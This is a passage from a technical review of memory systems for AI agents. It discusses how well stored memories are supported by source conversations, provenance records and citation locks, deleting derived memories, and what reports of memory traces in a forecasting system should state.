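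Many memories have no single source. Of the memories that their citations supported, 23 per cent in LoCoMo and 15 per cent in HaluMem-Medium needed several passages together. Liu and Zhao give the example of a memory that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. It contains at least three claims: the user moved, the user has a new job, and the job was the reason for the move. The memory is valid only if the evidence supports all of them.

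They also prove that a checker can't handle such cases if it examines one passage at a time. Suppose it accepts a memory when

$$\max_k V(m, e_k) \geq \tau$$

where $V(m, e_k)$ is the support that passage $e_k$ gives to memory $m$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If one passage scores 0.4, another scores 0.3, and the two together would score 0.9, a checker with a threshold of 0.5 rejects a valid memory. Dividing credit is also difficult. Removing either passage destroys the support completely, so each has a deletion effect equal to the whole. This is the reverse of two interchangeable memories, where removing either one changes nothing.

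Combining passages can also create claims that appear in none of them. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and had a supportive social network. According to the stored memory, she was actively building the academy and her network was supporting the effort. Both claims resemble something in the conversation, so a reader who checked quickly might accept them.

Automatic checks didn't solve this. Across three language models and three ways of checking, the models accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of the unsupported memories. More detailed checking led one model to reject most valid memories. When Liu and Zhao had it verify four additional facts, all true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent.

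Each rewrite adds a step between a stored memory and its source. Among the memories one model wrote, the share with a changed event time rose from 8.4 per cent at first to 69.7 per cent after four rounds of rewriting. The share that changed whether something was planned, uncertain or completed rose from 15.8 to 78.1 per cent. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause.

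All these tests check whether the history *supports* a memory. The wider search may find a passage that justifies a memory but that the model never used, as can happen with citations in an answer.

#### Keeping a record of sources

A system can record the path when it writes each memory. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe a store in which every entry $x$ has a record

$$\pi(x) = \langle o(x),\, t(x),\, \mathrm{ev}(x)\rangle$$

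The origin $o(x)$ records, for example, whether the entry came from a document, a dialogue or an inference. The time $t(x)$ is when the system created the entry, and $\mathrm{ev}(x)$ points back to the original material, sometimes through intermediate summaries. One part of the store copies the user's notes by fixed rules, without a language model rewriting them, so its entries are easy to trace to their sources.

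Answers follow a rule called a citation lock. The agent may cite only entries it has opened, and it must decline to answer unless every claim has support from a cited entry. Zhu and Wu argue that this makes fabrication structurally impossible, but software can directly enforce only the restriction on which entries the agent cites. The agent could still misstate an entry it opened and cited. Read literally, the rule also excludes claims that need two entries together, because it requires a single entry to support each claim. Liu and Zhao found such claims to be common.

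The system answered 95.6 per cent of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6 per cent on LoCoMo, ahead of the best published results by 0.73 and 1.10 percentage points. These figures don't measure whether the evidence pointers lead to the right material. Zhu and Wu found that removing one of the two search methods lowered the scores by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but they left tests of the other components for later. We therefore can't tell how much the source records contributed to the accuracy, or how often they are correct.

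Source records matter most when someone wants to remove information, because deleting a message leaves any memory that a model wrote from it. *Forget the Lineage* reports that one version of mem0, a memory system for agents, even copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a remedy in which the system uses the recorded sources to withdraw every summary that used the deleted message, then rebuilds each one from whatever remains. This requires complete source records, which the benchmark provides, so the remedy works there by design. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that systems which condense their memories into summaries may already have destroyed the links needed for such a deletion. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deleted content can reappear unless the system also deletes the messages derived from it.

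Those records may need to include more than a list of messages. *MemShift* (2026) proposes storing how many events each source contained, which version of a definition the system applied, and which model wrote the memory. If the definition of "regular customer" changes from three orders a year to five, a memory that uses the term may become wrong even though its sources haven't changed.

### What a report of a trace should state

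A report that calls a memory trace an explanation should include enough information for readers to check what "explanation" covers. The table lists this information and what Philps and colleagues provide for the chart with the January 2007 memory.

| What to state | CLA's 2019 chart |
|---|---|
| The output that the trace explains | The weights mix forecasts, but the chart attaches them to investment returns |
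| What a memory contains, and the data behind it | A network that trained on four quarters of data |
| The matching rule, and whether readers can view the matched data | Autoencoder error, which doesn't require the old data |
| Every route to the output, with its size | The base learner is in the mixture, but its weight is missing |
| All recall weights, or the cut-off | Only the model with the highest weight |
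| What changes when the memory is absent | No figures |
| How stable the trace is between runs | One run of five |
| How well people predict the system with and without the trace | No test |

Several of the gaps would be easy to fill, because the simulation already computes the weights and could run again without a chosen memory. Testing the trace on people would take more work, but Peng and colleagues found a difference between forecasters in a study of just 24 participants.

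The report should also name the data and conditions used to test the trace, since the ProtoTS weights seem to have been informative on one team's data and almost constant on another's. Given the information published so far, the CLA chart is best described as a dated record of which model had the most weight in one simulation.
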